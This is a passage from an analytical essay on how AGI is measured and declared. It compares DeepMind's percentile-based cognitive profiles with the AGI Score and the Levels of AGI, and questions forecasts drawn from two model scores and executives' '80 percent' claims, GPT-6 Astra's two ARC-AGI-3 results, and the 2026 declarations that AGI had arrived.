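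2. **Test people.** A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should represent the adult population, except that everyone in it has finished high school or the equivalent.
3. **Compare them.** For each faculty, the grader works out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. If 1,000 adults do the memory tasks and the system scores higher than 620 of them, its result for memory is 62 percent.

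That 62 percent has a clear unit, a share of people, whereas the AGI Score has no human results to compare with GPT-5's 40 percent for working memory. The profile also shows each gap and doesn't add the results together, so a strong result can't compensate for a weak one.

The accuracy of a profile depends on the number of people in the sample. With 100 adults, a result of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, and a single person separates the 99th percentile from the top. With 1,000 adults, the margin is about three points. Burnell and colleagues also want graders to report the uncertainty that comes from poor tasks, tasks that measure the wrong ability, and AI systems tending to give different answers to the same question.

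They would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, so a chatbot that came with a database of past conversations could get credit for remembering them, which the AGI Score doesn't allow. But they admit that looking up historical events on the internet shows how well a system searches rather than what it remembers, and they let graders decide how to treat tools in each test.

### The levels of 2023

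Google DeepMind had compared AI with people before. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, graded systems by performance and by generality. Three of the eight authors, including Morris and Shane Legg, also worked on the 2026 framework. Above a level for systems that aren't AI at all, the scheme has five levels of performance:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
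| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Generality has only two columns, "narrow" and "general". The Go program AlphaGo counts as a narrow virtuoso. To be rated general at a given level, a system has to meet that level's standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of September 2023 at level 1 because they wrote short essays and simple code competently but fell short on most other tasks, such as mathematics.

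That placement was a judgment, because the scheme had no list of tasks and no results from people. Morris and colleagues say that an unambiguous classification would require a standard benchmark. There was no test to settle whether the chatbots of 2023 belonged at level 2. The 2026 protocol describes how to get the missing measurements.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed a finer scale of generality, whose fourth level is mastery of most human cognitive domains. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that the 2023 scheme allowed only two values for generality. A profile avoids this problem because a reader can pick any standard and count the faculties that meet it.

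### Eight strong faculties and two weak ones

Suppose a system beats 90 percent of adults on eight of ten faculties but only 5 percent on the other two, executive functions and social cognition. Its average is (8 × 90 + 2 × 5) / 10, or 73 percent. A system that beats 73 percent of adults on every faculty has the same average, and so does a system with the same scores but any of the 44 other possible pairs of weak faculties.

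The grader could instead calculate one overall score for the system and for every person, and compare them. The system scores higher than about 83 percent of people if results on each faculty follow a bell curve and any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, the upper end of what Ilić and Gignac report for pairs of human tests. Although 19 out of 20 adults would plan better than the system, an employer who knew only this ranking would probably expect it to plan a project at least as well as most applicants.

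The employer's mistake would be natural, because people rarely have profiles like this. Under the same assumptions, someone at the 90th percentile on one faculty has about a 1 in 240 chance of being at or below the 5th percentile on another given faculty.

Someone who sees the profile can use the system for its strengths. A publisher might have it check manuscripts for errors but wouldn't let it run a six-month project or answer angry letters from authors. Burnell and colleagues expect weak planning to cause trouble in long tasks and weak social understanding in complicated dealings with people, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate these links.

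Under the 2023 scheme, this system might qualify as an "Expert AGI", which has to meet the 90th-percentile standard only on "most" tasks. It would meet that standard on 80 percent of tasks if they were spread evenly over the faculties and skilled adults did about as well as the rest of the sample.

### Which people?

The unit is clear only once somebody has chosen the people. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, tested 18 language models and 36 people on tasks involving metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The people belonged to three groups of 12, whose average scores were close together:

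| Test-takers | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Best model | 66.8 |
| Engineers | 66.7 |
| PhD students | 65.8 |
| High-school students | 62.7 |
| Median model | 57.9 |

A model that scored 64 would be above the average high-school student and below the average PhD student. The choice of group matters because the groups are a few points apart, while the models' scores ranged from 42.3 to 66.8. The groups are too small to show how engineers compare with students in general.

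The choice of comparison group can matter far more for specialist skills. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English writing only with that of fluent, literate English speakers. The 2026 framework uses a broad sample for everything. Suppose 5 percent of adults can program, and a system programs better than 10 percent of them. Because it also beats the 95 percent who can't program, it beats 95.5 percent of all adults. The 10 percent figure matters to a software company, but the 95.5 percent figure would matter more to someone asking whether AI has the breadth of an ordinary person.

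"Educated adult" is also somewhat open to interpretation. The 2026 framework sets a minimum of a high school education, which is a lower standard than the AGI Score's "well-educated adult", and doesn't specify which country the sample should represent. The same system would look worse when compared with adults from a country with excellent schools.

An expert baseline is useful for deciding whether to hand professional work to AI, but it is a poor definition of AGI because no one is an expert in everything.

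### Does anyone match the median on everything?

Few people score at the median in every faculty, so a system that did would have an unusually even profile. The table illustrates this for ten faculties, assuming as before that scores in each faculty follow a bell curve and that scores in any two faculties correlate at 0.5.

| System's percentile on every faculty | People it beats on all ten | People who beat it on all ten |
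|---|---|---|
| 50th | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| 90th | 60 percent | About 1 in 600 |
| 99th | 93 percent | About 1 in 100,000 |

Out of every 11 people, the system in the first row beats one at everything and loses to one at everything. The other nine are each better than the system at some things and worse at others. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches the capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This is correct for each faculty separately, but it doesn't mean the system could replace any given person in the bottom half.

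They also say that a system below the median on one or more faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". By that standard, ten out of 11 people have significant cognitive weaknesses. A lower cut-off would make more sense, although even at the 5th percentile about a quarter of people would fall short on at least one faculty. (If the faculties are more strongly correlated than 0.5, fewer people would.)

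One can reasonably defend asking more of a machine than of a typical person, because a person who is bad at arithmetic can choose a job that doesn't need it, while people expect an AGI to do any job it is given. But then scoring at the median on every faculty is a standard chosen for AGI, and calling it "human-level" is a little misleading.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind people on any of the ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence. They don't say which profile, if any, would count as AGI.

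### Above and near the top of the human range

A system that beats everyone in the sample gets 100 percent, whether it does twice as well as the best person or ten times as well. The framework's illustrations use standardized scores, which can show how a system compares beyond the best person, but these measure distance rather than the share of people it beats. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's maximum as a benchmark because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. They add that no practical sample will include the full range of human ability, so a system at the 99th percentile on everything would need further study.

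Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. In Li and colleagues' pilot study, every person scored 100 percent on two of the 15 functions. A model that scored 98 percent on either would rank below all of them, even though its work might be almost as useful. Graders should therefore publish the task scores next to the percentiles.

### Gaps within a faculty

The framework keeps a strong result in one faculty from offsetting a weak result in another, but results can still offset each other within a faculty. To give a system one result for memory, a grader has to combine its results on many memory tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest either simply aggregating them or using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together.

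DeepMind's memory faculty includes knowledge of the world, memory for events, memory for skills, remembering to do something later, and forgetting what is out of date. A language model with encyclopedic knowledge but no memory of the previous day could score near the middle of the human range for this faculty. GPT-5's inability to store new memories is easier to see in the AGI Score because memory storage is a separate domain there. DeepMind's learning faculty might reveal the problem, but only if its tasks test whether the system retains what it learns.

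*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 openly available models and found a gap of this kind. In one test, the models and people repeated lists of digits.

| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Nine digits, forward | 75.0 percent correct | 32.7 percent correct |
| Three digits, backward | 61.1 percent correct | 96.1 percent correct |
| Average of the two | 68 percent | 64 percent |

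The average puts the models slightly ahead and hides the fact that they often failed at something almost every adult can do.

This test also shows how hard it is to give people and models the same conditions. The digits stayed visible in the models' prompts, while the people had to remember them, so Hou and colleagues don't treat the results as estimates of memory capacity. But if the people could also see the digits, the forward test would measure only copying.

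Hou and colleagues then sorted the 13 tests into five groups, such as working memory and metacognition, and checked whether a model's results on the other tests in a group helped to predict its result on a given test. These groups weren't reliably better for prediction than random groups of the same sizes. This suggests that a model's result for one faculty may not predict its performance on other tasks for that faculty. The evidence isn't decisive, because the groups contained only two or three tests each and differed from DeepMind's faculties, and the study didn't include the leading commercial models.

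### Is the list of faculties complete?

Burnell and colleagues only hypothesize that their ten faculties capture the key abilities, and they expect to revise the list. They leave out the details of touch, smell and temperature because it's unclear how much these senses matter for intelligence. They don't count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware, although they recommend measuring it throughout. They also don't list creativity separately, because people disagree about what counts as high-quality creative work and the list already includes some of its components, such as flexible thinking.

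*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) uses a different list of 14 domains, including emotion, creativity, cultural competence and moral reasoning. DeepMind's taxonomy covers parts of these under other headings, such as social norms under social cognition, but moral reasoning has no obvious place in it.

So the 2026 list can be criticized as incomplete, just as the 2012 one can. But a missing item affects a profile less than it affects a single score. If Hendrycks and colleagues added an eleventh domain with equal weight and GPT-5 scored zero in it, its AGI Score would fall from 57 to 52 percent. A system's ten existing results would stay the same if DeepMind added an eleventh faculty, and only claims about "all" faculties would need to be reconsidered.

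The percentiles in DeepMind's framework also have no meaning for tasks that no person can do. Some AI systems, for example, can generate images directly or perceive their surroundings by laser.

### The competition to build the tests

Much of the list had no good private tests, so DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, asked the public to build some. In the launch post, Burnell and colleagues named the five faculties with the greatest shortage: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, with two awards of $10,000 for each faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000 each. Entries closed on April 16, 2026.

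GAUGE won one of the four grand prizes, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026), an announcement from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. GAUGE tests metacognition by asking a model how confident it is and then checking whether it declines to answer when unsure. The researchers tried it on eight models, but the announcement mentions no results from people.

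Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions. One of its developers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In one set of games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. Five people tried the other set, which involves battles between creatures, and found it quite easy.

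Turn Bench seems to reveal a real weakness, but five people are far too few for a percentile, since the only possible results would be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. The games are also available online, so they no longer meet the condition that tests stay private.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry, a scheduling test that used no human results. Models assigned employees to shifts, and the test compared their schedules with the best possible ones, which a program had calculated. This scale can measure systems that outperform everyone, but it doesn't show how a system compares with people. The results show why a profile is useful even within one test. GPT-5.4 averaged 71.4 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 63.1, but on the largest schedules Claude scored 47.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 31.2.

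The Turn Bench developer doubts the whole approach. He finds it odd to say that language models have "cognitive abilities", since the resemblance between human and machine intelligence does not extend to their internal workings. He also points out that a score depends on how well the prompt brings out a model's ability, and that psychologists have decades of evidence linking human tests to professional success, while little such evidence exists for language models. The first objection does little to weaken a framework that deliberately measures what a system can do and ignores how it does it. The lack of evidence about real work is more serious, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge it.

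Nobody appears to have published a profile of a real model on all ten faculties. The three profiles in DeepMind's paper are of hypothetical systems. *AwarenessBench* and *CogBattery* come closest, though neither follows DeepMind's protocol or uses a representative sample of adults. Of the 13 functions on which Li and colleagues could compare models with people, the top model results beat the averages of all three human groups on nine, but the median model did so on only one. Metacognition was one of the clearest weaknesses of the models that Hou and colleagues tested. People scored 0.71 and the models averaged 0.57 on a measure of how well confidence predicts whether an answer is right, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a test that let them bet high or low, 37 of the 54 models never varied their bet.

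## Does a high score show that AGI is near?

Neither a profile nor an AGI Score includes a date for AGI, but it's easy to calculate one from two models' scores. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 about 29 months later, in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 but was still 43 points short of 100 percent. If scores kept rising at that rate, OpenAI's models would gain the remaining points in about 42 months (43 / 30 × 29) and reach 100 percent in early 2029.

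### A straight line through two scores

A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit doesn't show that progress was steady. A model from mid-2024 might have scored 30 or 55, and those two scores would lead to very different forecasts.

The date also depends on choices unrelated to the pace of research, such as who grades GPT-5 and how a researcher scales the domain results.

| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | A straight line reaches 100 in |
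|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 27 | 57 | January 2029 |
| GPT-5 graded three points higher | 27 | 60 | July 2028 |
| GPT-5 graded three points lower | 27 | 54 | September 2029 |
| Square root of each domain result | 39.3 | 70.1 | December 2027 |
| Square of each domain result | 14.5 | 42.3 | August 2030 |

The earliest and latest dates are more than two and a half years apart, although the models' answers are the same in every row.

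If each domain is extrapolated separately, the total stops rising at 77 percent, because memory storage, memory retrieval and speed gained nothing. Reading and writing, together with mathematics, accounted for ten of the 30 points gained, and GPT-5 already has full marks in both domains. At the old rate, reasoning would reach full marks in August 2026, visual processing in March 2029 and working memory in late 2032.

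Extending the trend in the total score gives 100 percent in 2029, but extending each domain's trend separately and then adding up the points never gives 100 percent. Neither forecast is sound. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage because they missed its pass marks, and we can't infer from those scores when somebody will find a method that works. If somebody does, the domain might go from zero to ten points in a single release.

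### Which gaps need a breakthrough?

A better way to forecast is to ask how hard each missing ability would be to add. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) does this for the AGI Score. Khoja co-authored the score, and Dan Hendrycks contributed to the essay. The essay sorts advances in AI into ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning models in 2024, and "paradigm shifts" such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary work will close nearly all the gaps and only one needs a breakthrough.

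| Gap | Their evidence in October 2025 | What they think it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On part of a spatial test, GPT-4o got 43.8 percent, GPT-5 70.8 and people 88.9 | Ordinary work |
| Knowing how the physical world behaves | The best models barely beat chance at judging whether videos were plausible | Probably ordinary work |
| Memory for spatial layouts | GPT-4o got 38.8 percent and GPT-5 59.7, still below the average person | Ordinary work |
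| Hallucinations | GPT-5 made up answers to over 30 percent of a set of questions, and Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often | Ordinary work |
| Hearing and speech | A startup's voice models were better than those of the largest AI companies | Ordinary work, with higher priority |
| Speed | GPT-5 was slow at some tasks involving sound, images or using a computer | Ordinary work |
| Memory storage | Models learned nothing lasting after training | A standard breakthrough |

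They attribute the missing points for reasoning mainly to problems with vision. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on pattern puzzles when the puzzles were presented in words instead of pictures. An engineer also found that models did much worse on a visual puzzle when it was enlarged, although its logic was unchanged.

The case that ordinary work will be enough is strongest for visual reasoning and spatial memory. OpenAI's models improved by 27 and 21 points on these two tests in about 15 months, starting from GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The case is weakest for understanding the physical world, where there was no such trend. Khoja and Hiscott argue only that general progress lifts many abilities and that significant improvement "would not surprise us". They acknowledge that others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, suspect this ability needs a more fundamental advance.

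On their account, ordinary work could raise GPT-5's score from 57 percent to at most 90 percent, and the last ten points would depend on memory storage. They expect a standard breakthrough to be enough for those points because the largest AI companies are working on the problem and already have ideas, such as letting a model adjust its internal settings while it is in use. This is a reason for some optimism, but money and plausible ideas don't guarantee a breakthrough by a particular date.

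Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that a company will have publicly released a model that scores above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Such a score requires more than half of the points for memory storage, so the forecast depends heavily on the breakthrough. If ordinary work has an 80 percent chance of closing the other gaps by the end of 2028, and the breakthrough is independent of that work, then the chance of a breakthrough by then must be 0.5 / 0.8, or about 63 percent, for the overall chance to be 50 percent.

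The straight line reaches 95 percent in August 2028, four months before Khoja's even-odds date. That closeness is no reason to be more confident in the line, because Khoja's date depends on a judgment about memory research. Someone who expected a breakthrough in ten years could accept the rest of the essay and still give a much later date.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes nearly the opposite view. It lists six basic problems, including continual learning, generalization and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is too strong, since GPT-5 solved reasoning problems that GPT-4 couldn't. But the post is right that nobody can reliably predict how long a problem in basic science will take.

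### What has happened to the gaps since then?

Khoja's newsletter, *AI and Its Consequences*, lists the essay under December 30, 2025. In a note with the repost, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast he made with Hiscott.

Since then, models have improved most visibly at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott described models as below human level on the ARC-AGI puzzles. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a later and harder test in the series. It did so only under the more favorable of two sets of conditions.

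The evidence about speed is weaker. In a demonstration for *TIME*, Astra switched between desktop programs faster than a person would, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A company's demonstration of its own product doesn't show how the model would do on the AGI Score's ten speed tasks.

Continual learning still looks like the main obstacle. The research firm Forrester says in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Astra can teach itself within a session, but "the learning dies with the run". Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 an AGI, makes the same point about the shorthand that Astra invented while playing the games. Astra used the shorthand and then lost it, so it couldn't build on it in later tasks.

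ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test hearing, recall of facts or judgments about real video, so Astra's result doesn't show whether it has closed those gaps. A grader could learn more by giving Astra the tests that Khoja and Hiscott cited for GPT-5.

### Does a higher score mean more useful work?

A higher AGI Score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do more of the work people are paid for. Hendrycks and colleagues disclaim this inference. They leave out specialized know-how even when it is economically valuable, so a model could learn everything a tax accountant knows and its score would hardly rise.

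Other researchers measure work more directly. The Remote Labor Index, for example, tests AI agents on freelance projects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) covers both models that have AGI Scores.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Ratio |
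|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Score | 27 percent | 57 percent | 2.1 |
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61 |

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. Even with the full reduction, GPT-5's time horizon would be about 49 times as long as GPT-4's.

The AGI Score roughly doubled while the time horizon grew about fiftyfold or sixtyfold, so neither ratio measures progress in general. The AGI Score has a maximum, and a model that already has full marks in mathematics can't gain more points by getting better at it. Time horizons have no maximum, although METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

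GPT-5 does better on both measures, but two models are too few to establish how closely the AGI Score tracks useful work. Any two measures that both rise from one model to the other have a correlation of exactly 1, and either measure would have the same correlation with the models' release dates.

The AGI Score is probably related to the ability to do jobs, since a model that can't see will lose points for vision and fail at jobs that involve drawings. But jobs combine abilities over long periods, and the AGI Score mostly tests abilities one at a time. GPT-5's time horizon of three and a half hours is less than half a working day, and a full-time job requires someone to remember what happened last month. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, Altman called it a significant step toward AGI but said it still lacked important things, including the ability to "continuously learn" after release. *‘It’s missing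 something’ (2025)* connects this weakness to the models' inability to do a full-time job.

Astra's results show that one kind of ability can be a misleading guide to others. According to figures from OpenAI that AGI Society collected, Astra got 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath but only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Few mathematicians could match the FrontierMath score, and someone who knew only that score would probably expect Astra to do very well on the other tests.

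Huxiu reports that an AI system running a small shop in San Francisco by itself fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily, and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop isn't enough to establish how AI does in business generally, but a test of arithmetic, reading and memory could easily miss skills such as knowing when to refuse a request for leave.

### What executives mean by "80 percent"

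Several reports in 2026 said that OpenAI was 80 percent of the way to AGI. The figure came from remarks by two of its executives on at least three occasions, and none of those remarks reported a test result. A reader could easily mistake the figure for Astra's score on the scale where GPT-5 scored 57.

The August figure comes from *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a *TIME* article based on interviews with the company's leaders. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports it as an estimate by Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, that the company was about 80 percent of the way to AGI. Infobae notes that this was an internal estimate rather than a scientific measurement.

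Chen's figure sounds like a share of the work completed. To calculate that share, he would have to know how much work remained, and researchers disagree about this when they discuss continual learning. His estimate still has some value, because an experienced head of research may have a better sense of this than most people. It shows that Chen was optimistic, but not what OpenAI still had to do.

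In the earlier interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether he agreed with Jensen Huang that AGI had been achieved. Brockman replied that people define AGI differently and that deciding where to draw the line was more of a "vibe" than a science. Kantrowitz concluded that Brockman wasn't there yet, and Brockman answered, "I'm basically like 70-80% there."

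It isn't clear what Brockman's 70 to 80 percent is a percentage of. He might have meant that OpenAI had most of the technology it needed, or that he was 70 to 80 percent persuaded that existing systems already counted as AGI. Under what he called his personal definition, AGI would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. He said existing models fell short because they still struggled with some very basic tasks.

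Later in the interview he said that new models in December 2025 had gone from doing about 20 percent of "your tasks" to about 80 percent. This figure at least has a unit, a share of someone's tasks, but he didn't say whose tasks he meant or cite any count of them. His examples were building a website and programming.

Brockman gave the figure again during the court case between Elon Musk and Altman. According to *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, he called the models smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world", and said that society was still working out how to integrate them. The missing 20 percent seems to be largely deployment. A company could close that gap by connecting a model to its customer records, without changing the model's AGI Score.

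eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reports that Altman, who avoided percentages, expected to have an internal system by the end of 2026 that OpenAI would call AGI. He put particular weight on inventing new things, and hoped Astra would be the first model to do so in a way that mattered. So even within OpenAI, leaders emphasized different achievements.

### Two scores for the same model

Astra's release on September 3 brought a much more impressive result into the debate. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent for the same model on the same private set of games.

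Each game is a small, abstract, turn-based world. It comes with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The score depends on both finishing and using few actions, because ARC Prize wants to measure how much experience a system needs to learn something new.

The two scores come from different harnesses, meaning the software that passes information between the game and the model:

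- **The Standard harness** works the same way for every company's models. The model can write notes and carry them forward through a game, but it has to decide what to keep.
- **The Provider Adapter harness** lets the model use features that its developer designed. OpenAI's software preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that Astra can continue from its earlier work.

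ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before acting. These are four of them:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did almost as well with no extra reasoning as with a great deal of it. With the Standard harness, its score varied by 45 points depending on the amount of reasoning. This suggests that Astra could often learn a game but had trouble keeping track of what it had learned when it had only its own notes. On the games it solved with both setups, Astra was about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter and used about half as much text.

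The Standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since every model gets the same help. The higher score better shows what a customer could do with Astra and OpenAI's software together. The two scores differ by 37 points, and the disagreement over which to use is the same as the one over whether a database should count as memory.

Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also needed about half as many actions as people, on average. ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. It had predicted that people would remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this didn't happen. For anyone who regards efficient learning as the mark of intelligence, this is stronger evidence than a high exam score.

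ARC Prize nevertheless writes, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra's score of 62.7 percent is well short of that.

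The result would barely change an AGI Score, because adaptation counts for only one point. A model with GPT-5's profile that learned to adapt perfectly would go from 57 to 58 percent.

### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

At the press briefing for Astra, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". According to Huxiu, one of them asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman said the term no longer had anything to do with the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept related to OpenAI's mission and spirit.

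Declaring AGI once had legal consequences. Under their original agreement, Huxiu explains, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. In October 2025 the companies added a requirement that independent experts verify any such declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the arrangement with fixed dates, so by September an executive could announce AGI without affecting the contract. Huxiu reasonably declines to infer a motive from this, but the change did reduce the consequences of using the word loosely.

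Brockman was more direct in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which he recorded before the announcement. He said that he personally did "think we're there", a remark that AGI Society quotes. In the same interview he admired Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test that a machine could pass or fail, but he offered no such test for his own claim.

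Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6, his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. He had a commercial interest in the claim. Revell reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with another 400,000 on the way. That interest is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong. His post contained none, and Gary Marcus, who co-authored the AGI Score, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

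Forrester published its definition of AGI in August 2025 and used it to conclude that Astra was a "competent AGI", the first of its four stages. The definition's three criteria are learning, building tools and collaboration. Forrester judged that Astra clearly built its own tools and barely passed on learning, but it called collaboration "the thin leg" because models didn't adapt to a person's preferences over months.

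Writing down the criteria a year in advance is much better than deciding afterward. But Forrester's general definition requires software to pursue goals "across domains", while its first stage requires only that a system act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could therefore qualify as a competent AGI without being general in the sense most people mean.

People who define AGI differently can go on disagreeing about any system, however capable it is. Someone who requires a robot that can make coffee won't call a program AGI even if it has automated every office job. Continued disagreement therefore doesn't show that AGI hasn't arrived, contrary to Huxiu's argument that the debate would have ended if AI had crossed the threshold.

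### How Astra compares with the proposed tests

AGI Society took the more useful approach of comparing the public evidence about Astra with tests researchers had already proposed. For the first two tests in this table, it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The other entries follow from each test's requirements and the results the paper lists for Astra.

| Proposed test | What a system has to do | Evidence about Astra |
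|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Converse like a person | From earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something that its designers can't explain through its design | From earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | Direct: 62.7 and 99.9 percent |
| Anytime Universal Intelligence Test | Adapt to many computer-generated environments | Indirect, from ARC-AGI-3 |
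| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Match a given share of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks | Indirect: most of the results are percentages of questions or tasks, not comparisons with people |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | Indirect, from tests such as AutomationBench |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | None among the listed results, which don't involve a robot |

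The evidence is strongest for tests that run entirely on a computer. For most of the others, it comes from a related task or an older model. An older model succeeded at conversation, and Astra probably would too, since a newer model in the same series is unlikely to be worse at it. Performance in an on-screen game is much weaker evidence of how Astra would perform in a kitchen.

AGI Society also considered a test by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who proposed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. This resembles the 2012 roadmap's rule, with the threshold at 80 percent. Forrester objects that several of the tasks would require something closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and accuses Marcus of abandoning the definition he had helped write for the AGI Score. But the AGI Score wouldn't have supported Huang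 either, because nobody had published an AGI Score for Astra.

The comparison also showed how achievements can be credited to the wrong system. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had then formalized and checked it. If the proof is correct, it's evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but crediting Astra with the discovery would combine two systems' abilities into a profile that neither had.
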